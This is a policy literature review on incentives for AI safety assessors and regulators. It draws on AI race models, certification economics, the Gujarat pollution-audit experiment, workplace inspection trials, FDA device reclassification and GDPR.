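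Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, asked when a rule is worth having. In their model, two firms race over many rounds. A safe firm moves at speed 1 and an unsafe one at a higher speed *s*, but the unsafe firm may suffer a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. Firms tend to copy whoever is doing well rather than calculate the best strategy. If the prize is worth 100 per round of safe development, *s* is 1.5, and we ignore the comparatively small sales and safety costs along the way, two safe firms get 50 each. Two unsafe firms finish sooner and would get 75 each if neither had a disaster. An unsafe firm racing a safe one would get 150 if it avoided disaster, and the safe firm gets almost nothing.

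| Risk of disaster | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | What firms end up doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 | Unsafe, and both gain |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60 | Unsafe, and both lose |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | Safe |

Regulation helps in the middle row, where each firm prefers to cut corners whatever its rival does. Han and colleagues call this the dilemma zone. It covers risks from 1 − 1/*s* to 1 − 1/(3*s*), or from 33% to 78% when the speed *s* is 1.5. At higher risks firms are careful without regulation, while at lower risks a safety rule leaves both firms worse off by slowing their work. With more than two firms, the upper boundary rises and the range where firms are careful without regulation disappears, because a larger group is more likely to include a firm that cuts corners and wins.

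A small penalty has almost no effect in this race. In one of the main examples, an unsafe firm gets caught half the time but loses only that round's sales. Total sales are 4 per round, while the prize is worth 100 per round. When the finish is very far away, the prize hardly counts and the chance of getting caught matters a great deal. Firms may then be too cautious, and Han and colleagues find that lighter monitoring can leave them better off.

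Han, Pereira and colleagues extended this model in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020). A safe firm can now slow down an unsafe rival, for example by refusing to collaborate with it, though doing so also slows the safe firm. If the prize is large, punishment strong enough to stop both firms makes safe behaviour prevail throughout the dilemma zone, but punishment can also hold back useful innovation where the risk is low. Safe firms can instead speed each other up by sharing staff or knowledge, which in several scenarios encourages safety without holding back that innovation.

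The lower boundary of the dilemma zone depends on a measure of welfare that counts only the developers' average payoff. At a speed of 4, the zone starts at a risk of 75%, so a 50% chance of disaster counts as worth taking in the model. Han and colleagues report that sharing the damage among the racing firms doesn't change the results for a short race, but people outside the race could still lose far more than the firms gain. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that most such models assume the winner takes everything and neglect the social setting. Developers that sell rival products side by side for years have less to gain from finishing first.

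People don't follow the model closely either. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a race with speeds of 1 and 1.5 and set the maximum risk at 10%, 60% or 90%. They expected more safe choices at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. In exploratory analyses of 338 participants, the most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round, and people who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. If real developers react like this, catching one firm's shortcut could also prevent shortcuts by its rivals. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeats the game with frontier language models. They adopted more extreme policies than people did, so they are a doubtful stand-in for human players.

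### When the assessor faces the same choice

The deterrence condition applies to assessors too. Suppose a laboratory earns $50,000 a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for ten years if it passes the developer's product, but to lose it otherwise. Failing the product would cost the laboratory $500,000. If exposure as a lenient assessor would cost it $4 million, the laboratory has a financial reason to pass a bad product whenever the chance of exposure is below 12.5%.

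*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models this calculation for bond-rating agencies. An agency inflates a rating when its fee exceeds the expected loss from damage to its reputation. Investors discover the inflation only if the bond defaults, so the expected loss depends on how likely a bad bond is to default. In the laboratory's case, if its test is right 90% of the time and a bad product fails publicly 20% of the time, the chance of exposure is 18%, and the laboratory stays honest. If a bad product fails only 1% of the time, the chance of exposure is 0.9%, and the laboratory would need to have more than $55 million at stake to stay honest. Reputation is therefore a weak safeguard against rare disasters, even very large ones. Backchecks, which have measured leniency in several industries, can expose an assessor before a disaster happens.

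An assessor that never lies may still choose to reveal very little. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) showed that a monopoly certifier can earn the most by revealing only whether a product meets a minimal standard. Suppose product quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and buyers assume that any uncertified product is worthless. If the certifier passes every product, buyers value a certified product at the average, 0.5. Every seller will then pay almost 0.5 for the certificate, so the certifier takes nearly all the gains and buyers learn nothing. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that sellers have no need to bribe a certifier that reveals nothing.

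Quality is fixed in that model. If sellers choose their quality, a certifier has to reveal something to give them a reason to improve. *Strategic certification and provision of quality* (2001) finds that a certifier then raises quality, but not to the level it would reach if buyers were fully informed. *Coarse Grades* gives the example of Underwriters Laboratory, an American product-testing organisation that typically keeps its exact results confidential and issues a pass or a fail. By contrast, the US government's mandatory EnergyGuide label shows how much energy an appliance uses. A mandate can therefore require assessors to publish more than they would choose to.

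### Why more assessors can mean less truth

Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything they learn, while Bolton and colleagues found that two rating agencies can be worse than one. The findings differ largely because of who controls disclosure. Lizzeri's certifiers commit in advance to a rule about what they will disclose. In the ratings model, a firm sees the proposed rating first and pays only if it wants the rating published. Some investors in that model also take the ratings they see at face value.

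Suppose every assessor is honest but wrongly passes a bad product 10% of the time. With two independent assessors, a bad product has a 19% chance of at least one pass, and with five it has a 41% chance. Each extra assessor therefore helps a firm that shows buyers only a pass. Buyers would learn more from two results than from one, but the firm has no reason to publish a fail. A second assessor helps the firm more when tests are less accurate. At an error rate of 30%, it raises the chance of a pass from 30% to 51%.

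The damage from rating shopping depends on secrecy. *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* studies markets where outsiders can't tell which agencies a firm has approached, so the firm can publish only its highest ratings. A wary buyer who saw one certificate but knew that five assessors had tested the product would ask about the other four results. Under a mandate, though, even wary buyers may not help much. If the law accepts one certificate from any approved assessor, the firm can sell its product after a single lucky pass, even if other assessors failed it.

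The case for a single assessor has limits. Bolton and colleagues show that two honest agencies are better than one that inflates its ratings. Competition also lowers fees, which reduces both the immediate gain from lying and the future profits that an agency protects by being honest. In a two-period version of the model, these effects offset each other, and one agency does better than two. But fees cancel out in their measure of welfare, so a monopolist's higher fees don't count against it.

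Requiring firms to buy ratings from both agencies works better than letting them choose. Another remedy is to make firms pay before they see the result and to require publication of every rating. Upfront payment removes the agency's reason to inflate, and publication stops the firm from hiding a bad result. Neither step is enough alone. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the three main agencies on upfront payment, but Bolton and colleagues note that a firm could still arrange for an agency not to publish a bad rating. They also recommend oversight of agencies' methods, because an agency paid upfront gets the same fee for a sloppy test and so has less incentive to work carefully. Researchers tried a related package on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, and several proposals for AI would likewise change who pays the assessor.

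### Paying private regulators to be vigilant

Some proposals for AI would have governments set safety targets and license private regulators to check that developers meet them. Each developer would have to hire one of these regulators. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how a government should pay them. In the model, a careful regulator catches 60% of unsafe companies but loses 1 unit before any government payment, while a careless one catches none and breaks even. The government can't tell which regulators are careful, but companies know how careful theirs is before they decide whether to be safe.

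An obvious approach is to pay a bounty for each violation caught. The other approach, which Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, pays every regulator but takes the money back if the regulator missed a violation. With a payment of 1.2, the regulators' profits are:

| What companies do | Bounty, careful | Bounty, careless | Vigilant, careful | Vigilant, careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
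| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a careful regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most, because a company that can see how careful its regulator is will often do best by adjusting to it. Under the bounty, a careful regulator deters violations, so it has nothing to catch and loses money. Regulators then learn to be careless, and companies become unsafe again. A bigger bounty doesn't solve this. With a bounty of 2, a careful regulator would earn 0.2 while companies were always unsafe, but would fall back to −1 as soon as they responded by complying. The vigilant payment rewards deterrence even when there is nothing to catch. It has to exceed 1, the extra cost of being careful, and must be somewhat higher if careless regulators also catch some violations.

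In the inspection game, a larger reward for catching violations does lower the rate of cheating. Firms in that game have to guess whether an inspector will come, so there are always some that cheat, and inspectors always have violations to find. Bounties may therefore be less harmful if developers can't tell in advance how thorough a test will be.

Vigilant payments don't produce a stable result either. If companies become safe out of habit, the first row applies, and a careless regulator earns 1.2 instead of 0.2. Regulators then relax, and unsafe behaviour can return. A larger payment keeps more regulators careful, but it also keeps them working where, under the model's assumptions, the risk is worth taking. Bova and colleagues find that a government agency that had the same detection rate and always tried hard would prevent more unsafe behaviour than the private market. They still prefer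 the market on welfare grounds, because private regulators give up where regulation isn't worthwhile. That preference depends on the narrow welfare measure used in the race models. When they add harm to outsiders equal to 20% of the benefit of having the technology sooner, the case for regulation becomes much stronger and the concern about excessive regulation largely disappears.

The scheme needs someone to find the violations that a regulator missed, and Bova and colleagues accept that the government must monitor AI companies itself. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) proposes an alternative to government monitoring for skills, which are add-ons for language models. Several auditors vote on each skill, and those on the losing side forfeit part of a deposit. In a simulation with 20 auditors, honest ones nearly doubled their initial 100 tokens over 600 rounds, and auditors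 who were right 80% of the time still gained tokens. But the design assumes that most auditors are honest. If most shared a blind spot or wanted to please the same large developer, an auditor who reported the truth would forfeit part of the deposit.

Bova and colleagues also leave out bribery, collusion and regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. They acknowledge that a developer racing for a large prize could offer a regulator more than the government does. In their model, companies are matched with a regulator and don't choose one. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a market in which developers can choose and switch between licensed private regulators, comparing them on cost and efficiency. It suggests safeguards such as making regulators' staff sell their industry holdings and limiting how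 many of them come from AI companies. These safeguards address personal ties, but a regulator without such ties would still lose a client by being stricter than its competitors.

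## Controlled experiments on auditors, inspections and verified quality

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. The plants had to hire and pay their own auditors, so strict auditors risked losing clients. Auditors visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured its air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different way of running this mandate.

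The scheme already had safeguards. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, could audit at most 15 plants a year, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. An audit firm could not work for the same plant more than three years in a row. But the regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use and hardly reviewed them. Industry sued unsuccessfully to have the requirement scrapped, on the grounds that nobody was following up on the audits.

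Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, and auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the required visits and laboratory tests at about 40,000 rupees for textile factories, which made up most of the plants in the study. The average price was well below that cost, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

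The researchers worked with the regulator to change the audit terms for 233 of 473 plants, chosen at random. They assigned an auditor to each of these plants at random and paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced backchecks of 20% of the auditors' readings, typically ten days after the audit. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. The other 240 plants went on hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the same colleges backchecked a sample of these control plants too, without warning the auditors that this might happen.

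At the control plants, 59% of the backchecks for airborne particles were above the legal limit, but only 7% of the auditors' readings were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the backchecks. Across all pollutants, the auditors' readings showed compliance 29 percentage points more often than the backchecks. The new terms reduced these false passes by about 80%.

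The new terms did not eliminate misreporting. Auditors of treated plants still reported 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks. Some audit firms worked for both groups of plants, and the same firm reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants on the new terms, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest auditors.

### How the plants responded

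About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the treated plants than at the control plants. For one common measure of water pollution, a change of that size is about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and air pollution did not clearly change.

The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and many remained above the limit. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. A plant slightly over the limit received a closure notice or had its power cut off in fewer than 10% of cases, while a plant at more than ten times the limit did so in over 70%. Accurate audits therefore raised the expected penalty most for the worst polluters, and other plants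 had little reason to pollute less.

The estimate is sensitive to a few control plants with extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues believe the extreme readings are genuine, because those plants had long records of violations and other samples from them were also very dirty. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, but call the figures far from definitive.

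The results show how much an audit mandate's effect can depend on who chooses, pays and checks the auditor. They don't show whether having a mandate is better than having none, because every plant in the trial was already subject to one. The reform did nothing about plants that avoided the audit. In both groups, roughly 30% of plants filed no report in a given year. Some said they were exempt, some had closed, and some risked a penalty.

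More auditors wanted to take part at the new price than the trial had work for, though all were already certified. This is weak evidence that proper fees attract auditors, and it doesn't show whether a mandate can create a profession that doesn't yet exist.

### Why nobody knows which reform worked

The treated plants got the whole package, so comparing them with the control plants measures only the package's combined effect. Testing each part separately would have required more groups, such as one with backchecks but no central pool, and the experiment had too few plants for that.

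They also had reasons to doubt that each part would work on its own. If auditors get a higher fee but nobody checks their work, they can keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. Backchecks are a weak incentive if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency brings in business. Random assignment removes that reward, but an auditor whose fee doesn't cover the tests will still skip them.

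Accuracy pay started a year later than the rest, which provides some evidence of its effect. The pollution levels that auditors reported at treated plants had been drifting down during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. Control plants showed no similar jump. This suggests that accuracy pay made auditors more honest, but the researchers did not randomise the timing, so they can't rule out that something else changed at the treated plants at the same time.

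Higher fees alone are unlikely to explain why auditors became more honest. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor an extra 26,000 rupees per audit, while the average payment rose by only 21,000. An auditor who had previously measured nothing would have made about 5,000 rupees less per audit by becoming honest, so the threat of being caught probably mattered. This fits the models of assessor pay, in which money helps only if it depends on doing the job well.

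### Random safety inspections

A government can also send its own inspectors, who don't depend on the firm for their next contract. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 inspected firms with 409 similar uninspected firms. Injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison firms, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.1% to 17.7%. The cost of injuries fell by 26%, with a very wide interval from 8% to 51%.

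The researchers counted injuries using workers' compensation claims instead of the firms' own safety logs. Inspectors often find these logs incomplete and order firms to keep better ones, which can make a workplace look more dangerous even as it becomes safer. AI incident reports could be misleading in the same way if a new law made developers record more incidents.

Inspections did not noticeably hurt the firms. In testimony to Congress under the same title as the study, Levine (2012) reported that 4.4% of inspected firms had gone out of business by 2006, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The estimated effect on sales was close to zero, but the data were consistent with anything from an 8% fall to a 9% rise, so the study could have missed a moderate cost to firms.

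The study also wasn't quite a randomised experiment, because the researchers didn't have the list from which the agency had drawn its random sample. They chose the comparison firms themselves, matching on industry, region and size. In a review, the US Department of Labor therefore classed the study as non-experimental and rated its causal evidence "moderate". However, injury trends in the two groups had been similar before the inspections.

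The same researchers later studied a true lottery that the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) ran among 13,251 hazardous workplaces. According to *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy that funded the work, workplaces chosen for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries over about four years. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07), and the study found no significant effect on business outcomes. About a fifth of the chosen workplaces were never inspected, and 24% of the others were inspected within three years anyway, so the comparison understates the effect of an inspection.

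In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimated that each randomly allocated OSHA inspection reduced serious injuries by 9%, or 2.4 injuries, over five years. Each inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, or roughly $1,400 per serious injury avoided, excluding what firms spent on improvements. They also found that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where inspections were likely to help most. An AI regulator with few inspectors could gain from similar targeting, but it would first need enough data on past inspections and harms to predict where inspections would be useful.

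These studies are good evidence that inspecting a firm can make it safer. They are weaker evidence on competition, because the uninspected firms had to obey the same safety rules. Comparing the two groups therefore can't show whether the rules raised costs throughout an industry or discouraged new firms from entering.

### Verified malaria drugs in Uganda

*Can Good Products Drive Out Bad?* (Björkman Nyqvist, Svensson and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) tested how a reliable seller's entry affects drug quality without any new regulation, using an experiment in 99 Ugandan villages. In 49 randomly chosen villages, a non-profit organisation recruited a local woman to sell authentic malaria drugs at 20–30% below the usual price. Just under a year later, the researchers sent mystery shoppers to buy the same type of drug from the existing shops. They tested six pills from each shop with a handheld laser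 scanner that compares a pill's chemical fingerprint with that of a genuine one.

In the villages without the new seller, 37% of the shops selling these drugs sold fakes, meaning pills that failed the test for any reason. Buyers had little chance of spotting them. When ten people judged the drugs by appearance and packaging, their guesses explained only 3% of the variation in quality.

The new seller's arrival cut the share of the original shops selling fakes by 15–17 percentage points, or more than half. The original shops also lowered their prices by about 16%. Households in these villages were about 20% less likely to believe that their nearest shop sold fakes, so they seem to have noticed some of the improvement. They also bought about 30% more pills for each sick child they treated with this type of drug.

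Some of the fall in fakes may have come from shops that stopped selling malaria drugs. Shops were about eight percentage points more likely to stop where the new seller had arrived, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the gain came from shops improving and how much from bad sellers leaving the market.

The result gives some support to Ronnen's idea that competition can raise quality, but the drug seller was an unusual competitor. It was committed to selling genuine drugs and charged less than other sellers, and the experiment can't separate the effect of its quality from the effect of its price. In the researchers' model, an ordinary profit-seeking entrant would be expected to improve quality less, because two sellers of fakes can both stay in business.

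Families in Uganda could compare how quickly sick children recovered after taking drugs from different sellers, even though many of the children didn't have malaria. A bank could similarly learn which AI assistant makes fewer everyday mistakes, but not which is less prone to rare failures.

### Simulated AI companies

There seems to be no comparable field trial with AI developers or their auditors. Some researchers have instead used language models to simulate companies and regulators.

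*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market in which language models run six AI companies, a regulator and several investors for 40 rounds, each representing about a month. In one version, the companies pay the evaluator that scores them. A company can buy up to ten attempts at a benchmark in each round and publish only the best result. Paying companies also get early information about new tests.

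The researchers ran this version only twice with language models. Both times, the gap between benchmark scores and what customers got was slightly wider than in a market without the fees, and the average share of budgets spent on safety was about one percentage point lower. The wider gap is unsurprising because the simulation's rules let companies buy extra chances at a lucky score. The effect on competition was less clear. The market became less concentrated in both runs but more concentrated on average in 30 pairs of runs where simple fixed rules replaced the language models, and neither result is firm.

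The main experiment compared public benchmarks with secret ones, in ten runs of each design. Secrecy narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on ten of the 13 benchmarks but widened it on the other three. The secret tests weighted skills somewhat differently from the public ones. For example, a secret test of clinical reasoning gave less credit for medical knowledge and more for general reasoning, which the companies were already good at. Their scores went up although their products were no better for doctors. A regulator that mandates secret tests would therefore need to check that they measure the skills that customers need. Dave and colleagues present such findings as hypotheses to investigate, and write that the simulation "predicts no real market".

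In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had language models play a developer, a regulator and a user. The developer saves 0.5 by building an unsafe product but loses 1.5 if a strict regulator catches it. In one version, users can see the regulator's reputation before deciding whether to trust the product. When OpenAI's GPT-4o played all three roles in a single round, showing users this reputation made the players more trusting and more likely to follow the rules. When Mistral Large played them, users refused the product, developers built unsafe products and regulators stopped enforcing the rules. A government deciding whether to publish regulators' records would get opposite advice from the two models.

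Both models are now old, but newer ones would have the same main problem, which is that a language model has no shareholders to satisfy and loses nothing when it pays a simulated fine. Its choices may also reflect what people have written about AI companies and regulation, as Buscemi and colleagues suspect happened with GPT-4o. The instructions can also supply part of the answer. In *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), which adds commentators who investigate developers' claims, the prompt given to the players includes the claim that a cautious developer "potentially falls behind competitors", which is one of the things a study of mandates would need to test.

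### What carries over to AI

A regulator could assign auditors to AI developers and pay the auditors from a common fund, much as in Gujarat, but some details would have to change. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where getting to know a client takes a long time, as in financial auditing. This probably applies to frontier developers, whose systems and internal records are complicated.

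Backchecks are harder to copy in AI auditing. In Gujarat, a second team could return to the same pipe or chimney and measure the same pollutants with the same methods. Emissions vary from day to day, so one mismatch proves little, but a pattern of mismatches across hundreds of readings is hard to explain innocently. An AI auditor might examine only one or two of the few frontier developers each year, leaving few results to compare.

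Assessors can measure some AI properties in a similar way. Suppose one assessor reports that an assistant leaked private data in 10 of 1,000 test conversations, and a second runs 1,000 similar conversations on the same version and finds 30 leaks. Chance would rarely produce such a large difference, so the regulator has good reason to question the first report. But if a fault appears once in a million conversations, the second assessor has only about a one in a thousand chance of seeing it. Two honest assessors may also disagree about whether a developer's safeguards against misuse are "adequate", because no agreed measurement exists. Paying auditors to match the backcheck in such cases could teach them to guess what the second assessor will say.

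Brundage and colleagues argue that frontier developers' own safety evaluations fall short because the developers have poor incentives and don't fully understand the risks of what they build. The Gujarat reforms address the incentive problem. They could make an AI auditor report test results honestly, but they can't create good tests where none exist.

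## Natural experiments on safety, entry and innovation

Natural experiments can show whether a safety rule closes firms down or keeps new ones out, which the studies of workplace inspections cannot. If the number of firms fell by 8% where a rule tightened and grew by 2% elsewhere, the estimated effect is a fall of 10 percentage points. The estimate is right only if the number of firms would have changed by the same percentage in both groups had the rule not tightened, and nobody can observe whether it would have.

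### Staffing rules in American child care

American states regulate child care centres mainly by setting how many children each member of staff may look after and how much education staff need. *The Impact of Regulations on the Supply and Quality of Care* (Hotz and Xiao, 2011) uses census records of US centres with employees in 1987, 1992 and 1997. Over that decade, nine states introduced or changed a staffing ratio for infants, and 15 introduced or changed an education requirement for directors. The study compares changes in the number of centres per zip code in those states with changes elsewhere.

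The average rule allowed about 4.4 infants per staff member. Lowering this limit by one infant cut the number of childcare centres in an average zip code by 9–11%, and requiring one more year of schooling for directors cut the number by 3–4%. The remaining centres did not clearly hire more staff. Hotz and Xiao reason that, under a stricter ratio, these centres must either have taken fewer children or not fully complied.

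Poorer areas lost the most centres. The study's coefficients imply that tightening the ratio by one infant removed about a third of a centre from a zip code with a median household income of $25,000 (in 1997 dollars). The average across all zip codes was three or four centres. The effect reached zero at about $42,000, and a zip code at $56,000 gained about a quarter of a centre. Perhaps richer parents wanted more centre care once they trusted it more, while the extra cost mattered more in poor areas.

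Hotz and Xiao measured quality by accreditation from a national association of early-childhood educators, which is voluntary, involves a site visit and demands much more than any state's minimum. About 9% of centres had it in 1997. Tightening the ratio by one infant raised the share by about four percentage points. Closures alone can't explain this. If a tenth of centres closed and none was accredited, the share would rise only from 9.4% to 10.4%. Most of the increase would have to come from centres that newly earned accreditation, which fits Ronnen's prediction that good firms improve when a minimum standard forces their rivals to improve. Centres forced to hire more staff may also have already been most of the way to meeting the accreditor's standards.

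The education rule, by contrast, lowered the accredited share by 1.7 percentage points for each extra year of schooling it required of directors. States were regulating inputs, and a centre that has to pay for a better-educated director may cut spending on something that matters more to the children.

Hotz and Xiao conclude that the quality gains went mainly to richer areas, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on closures. Having a ratio rule, rather than none, raised accreditation by 1.8 points in rich areas and lowered it by 0.9 points in very poor ones, but most of these differences by income are not statistically significant. Tightening an existing ratio raised accreditation about equally in both.

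Some children probably moved to family day care homes, where one person looks after a few children under looser rules. The number of homes did not rise, but tightening the centres' ratio by one infant raised a home's yearly revenue by about $1,800, against an average of about $9,400 in 1997. Hotz and Xiao think much of this came from extra children rather than higher prices, since homes are cheap to open and competition should hold prices down. The increase was larger in richer areas, so it is unclear where the children who lost places in poorer areas went. The data do not cover care by relatives or babysitters.

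Parents in richer areas gained better centres, and sometimes more of them, and the people running day care homes earned more, but poorer families lost places. Children who moved to day care homes may also have learned less, because several studies that Hotz and Xiao cite find that preschool children learn more in centres.

The biggest reason to doubt the estimates is that states do not change their rules at random. The study controls for fixed differences between states, which often reverses the sign of an estimate, but it can't control for differences that develop over time. If parents in some states were starting to care more about quality, they might have voted for stricter rules and also paid for accredited centres.

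An AI mandate that covers only some products could similarly push customers toward alternatives it doesn't cover. A small bank that can't afford a certified assistant might build its own from a freely available, uncertified model.

### Lighter review of medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three risk classes. Makers of Class III devices generally need clinical evidence before they can sell, and firms in one survey put the average cost at $75 million. Makers of Class II devices typically show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which cost $24 million on average and delayed sales by ten months. Most makers of Class I devices only have to register. In the EU, where private bodies certify devices, the wait to sell a device also depends on the number of certifiers.

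Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened when the FDA moved device types to a lower class. On its own initiative, the agency moved 12 types from Class III to Class II, including daily-wear soft contact lenses. In 1996 and 1998 it also moved a larger group from Class II to Class I, including ventilator tubing. Rogers compared these device types with similar ones whose class did not change. Firms could hardly have planned for the changes, because the FDA took about ten years to announce the contact lens change and chose the 1996 group using an injury score it had not previously disclosed.

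The move from Class III to Class II had large effects:

| Per device type, per year | Before | Estimated increase |
|---|---|---|
| Patent applications | 8.3 | 11.6 |
| Devices submitted to the FDA | 0.95 | 3.0 |
| Firms submitting their first device | 0.07 | 0.42 |

The 600% increase in the last row is from a tiny base. A device type that had attracted a brand-new firm once every 14 years now attracted one about every two years. Submissions rose by about 850% among the firms with the least experience of FDA review and by about 50% among those with the most. Patenting also rose most at the smallest firms. Submissions jumped immediately while patents rose gradually, so some of the early submissions were probably not new inventions. Firms may have brought out products they had shelved or were already selling in Europe.

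The move from Class II to Class I had smaller effects. The number of new firms filing patents rose by 72%, but the increase in patents overall was not statistically significant in Rogers's preferred comparison. Outpatient procedures that used the devices became about 27% cheaper, but only about 13% cheaper when human coders instead of a language model matched devices to procedures.

These results suggest that premarket review had been keeping small firms out. They are indirect evidence about the effects of new mandates, because the FDA was removing a requirement from products it already considered fairly safe.

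### Did the devices stay safe?

After device types moved from Class III to Class II, reports of hospitalizations rose by about three a year per type, from a base of one every four years, although Rogers's abstract reports that severe adverse events did not increase. The increase is about the same size with all three comparison groups and is statistically significant with the preferred one. In slides on an earlier version, Rogers wrote that this kind of reclassification may make products less safe. But far more devices were coming to market, so injuries could have risen even if each device was as safe as before. Rogers could link only three of the 12 device types to data on how often doctors used them, too few to determine which explanation is right.

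After the move from Class II to Class I, hospitalisation reports fell by 1.8 a year relative to the preferred comparison group. There had been only 0.14 a year before the move, so most of the difference must come from reports rising for the comparison devices.

Fiedler, in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, discussed the earlier version and suggested the expansion of the FDA's adverse event database as a reason. The database added reports from hospitals and other users in 1991, from distributors in 1993 and from manufacturers in 1996, just as many devices moved to Class I. If this expansion added more reports for the comparison devices, the deregulated ones would look safer without having changed. The similar trends before 1996 are only weak evidence against this, because there were so few reports to compare.

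Rogers responds to this criticism in the December 2025 version. Serious reports from sources other than manufacturers also fell, and recalls of the deregulated devices eventually dropped to about half those of the comparison devices. These results make a pure reporting error less likely. But the recall data start in 2000, so nobody can check whether the two groups had similar recall rates before the change.

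Fiedler also doubted the estimates of overall benefit. The earlier version counted 20% of the market value of new patents as extra profit, and Fiedler asked whether that share was right and what had happened to research costs. He thought the Class III results were unlikely to apply to other Class III devices, because the ones the FDA chose to move were so different from the rest.

Rogers attributes the apparent safety gain to legal liability. In the 1990s, many courts treated FDA clearance of a Class II device as a defence against injury claims. A device that moved to Class I lost this protection, so its maker faced greater liability. Safety-related patents rose most and serious injuries fell most among large firms, which have assets to lose. This pattern fits both Rogers's explanation and Shavell's argument about liability, since small firms can escape large damages through bankruptcy.

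In 2015 the FDA dropped premarket review for more than 200 Class II device types, most of which had no such protection from lawsuits to lose. Rogers found no clear change in injuries or recalls, while the number of new firms filing patents nearly doubled within two years. This fits the liability explanation and suggests that the review had added little safety for those devices. It is also a reason to be wary of an AI mandate that shields certified developers from lawsuits, since losing the threat of lawsuits could reduce safety more than the certification test improves it.

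Rogers argues that standards can also replace part of premarket review. When a device moves from Class III to Class II, its maker no longer has to run a full clinical trial but usually has to meet requirements written for that device type. Such requirements can cover only failures that engineers already understand. Safety results were better for older device types. The move to Class II was estimated to make reported events more severe for device types that had been on the market for less than about 30 years, and less severe for older ones. For the move to Class I, the effect changed direction at about 63 years. These ages are uncertain, and the Class I pattern is no longer statistically significant with a different measure of harm.

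The findings are hard to apply to AI mainly because the devices were established types with decades of use, while leading AI developers release new models within months of each other and are still discovering how they fail. According to Rogers, moving to lighter review early can increase risk. The results are more useful for deciding when to relax an AI mandate than for deciding whether to start with one.

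### The EU's data protection regulation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU began enforcing on 25 May 2018, applies to any firm that serves people in the EU. It limits how firms use personal data and makes them audit their own data practices, with fines of up to 4% of global revenue. It only partly resembles a mandated trustworthiness standard, because it does not require a product to pass an outside test before sale. It is useful as evidence because it affected a large part of the software industry at once.

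Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018 as a user in France. They recorded which outside technology vendors each site used for advertising, hosting, audience measurement and other services. One week after GDPR enforcement began, sites were using 15% fewer vendors, and the vendor market was 17% more concentrated. Concentration rose because sites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors. If a site uses Google and four small vendors and drops one of the small ones, Google's share of its vendors rises from 20% to 25%.

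The increase came mainly from vendors owned by Google and Facebook. It did not depend on whether sites asked users for consent, which suggests the sites' own choices drove it. Johnson and colleagues propose that sites may expect a large vendor to have a better product or carry less legal risk. A bank that is responsible for its AI supplier's failures might likewise pick a famous developer over a small one that is equally safe.

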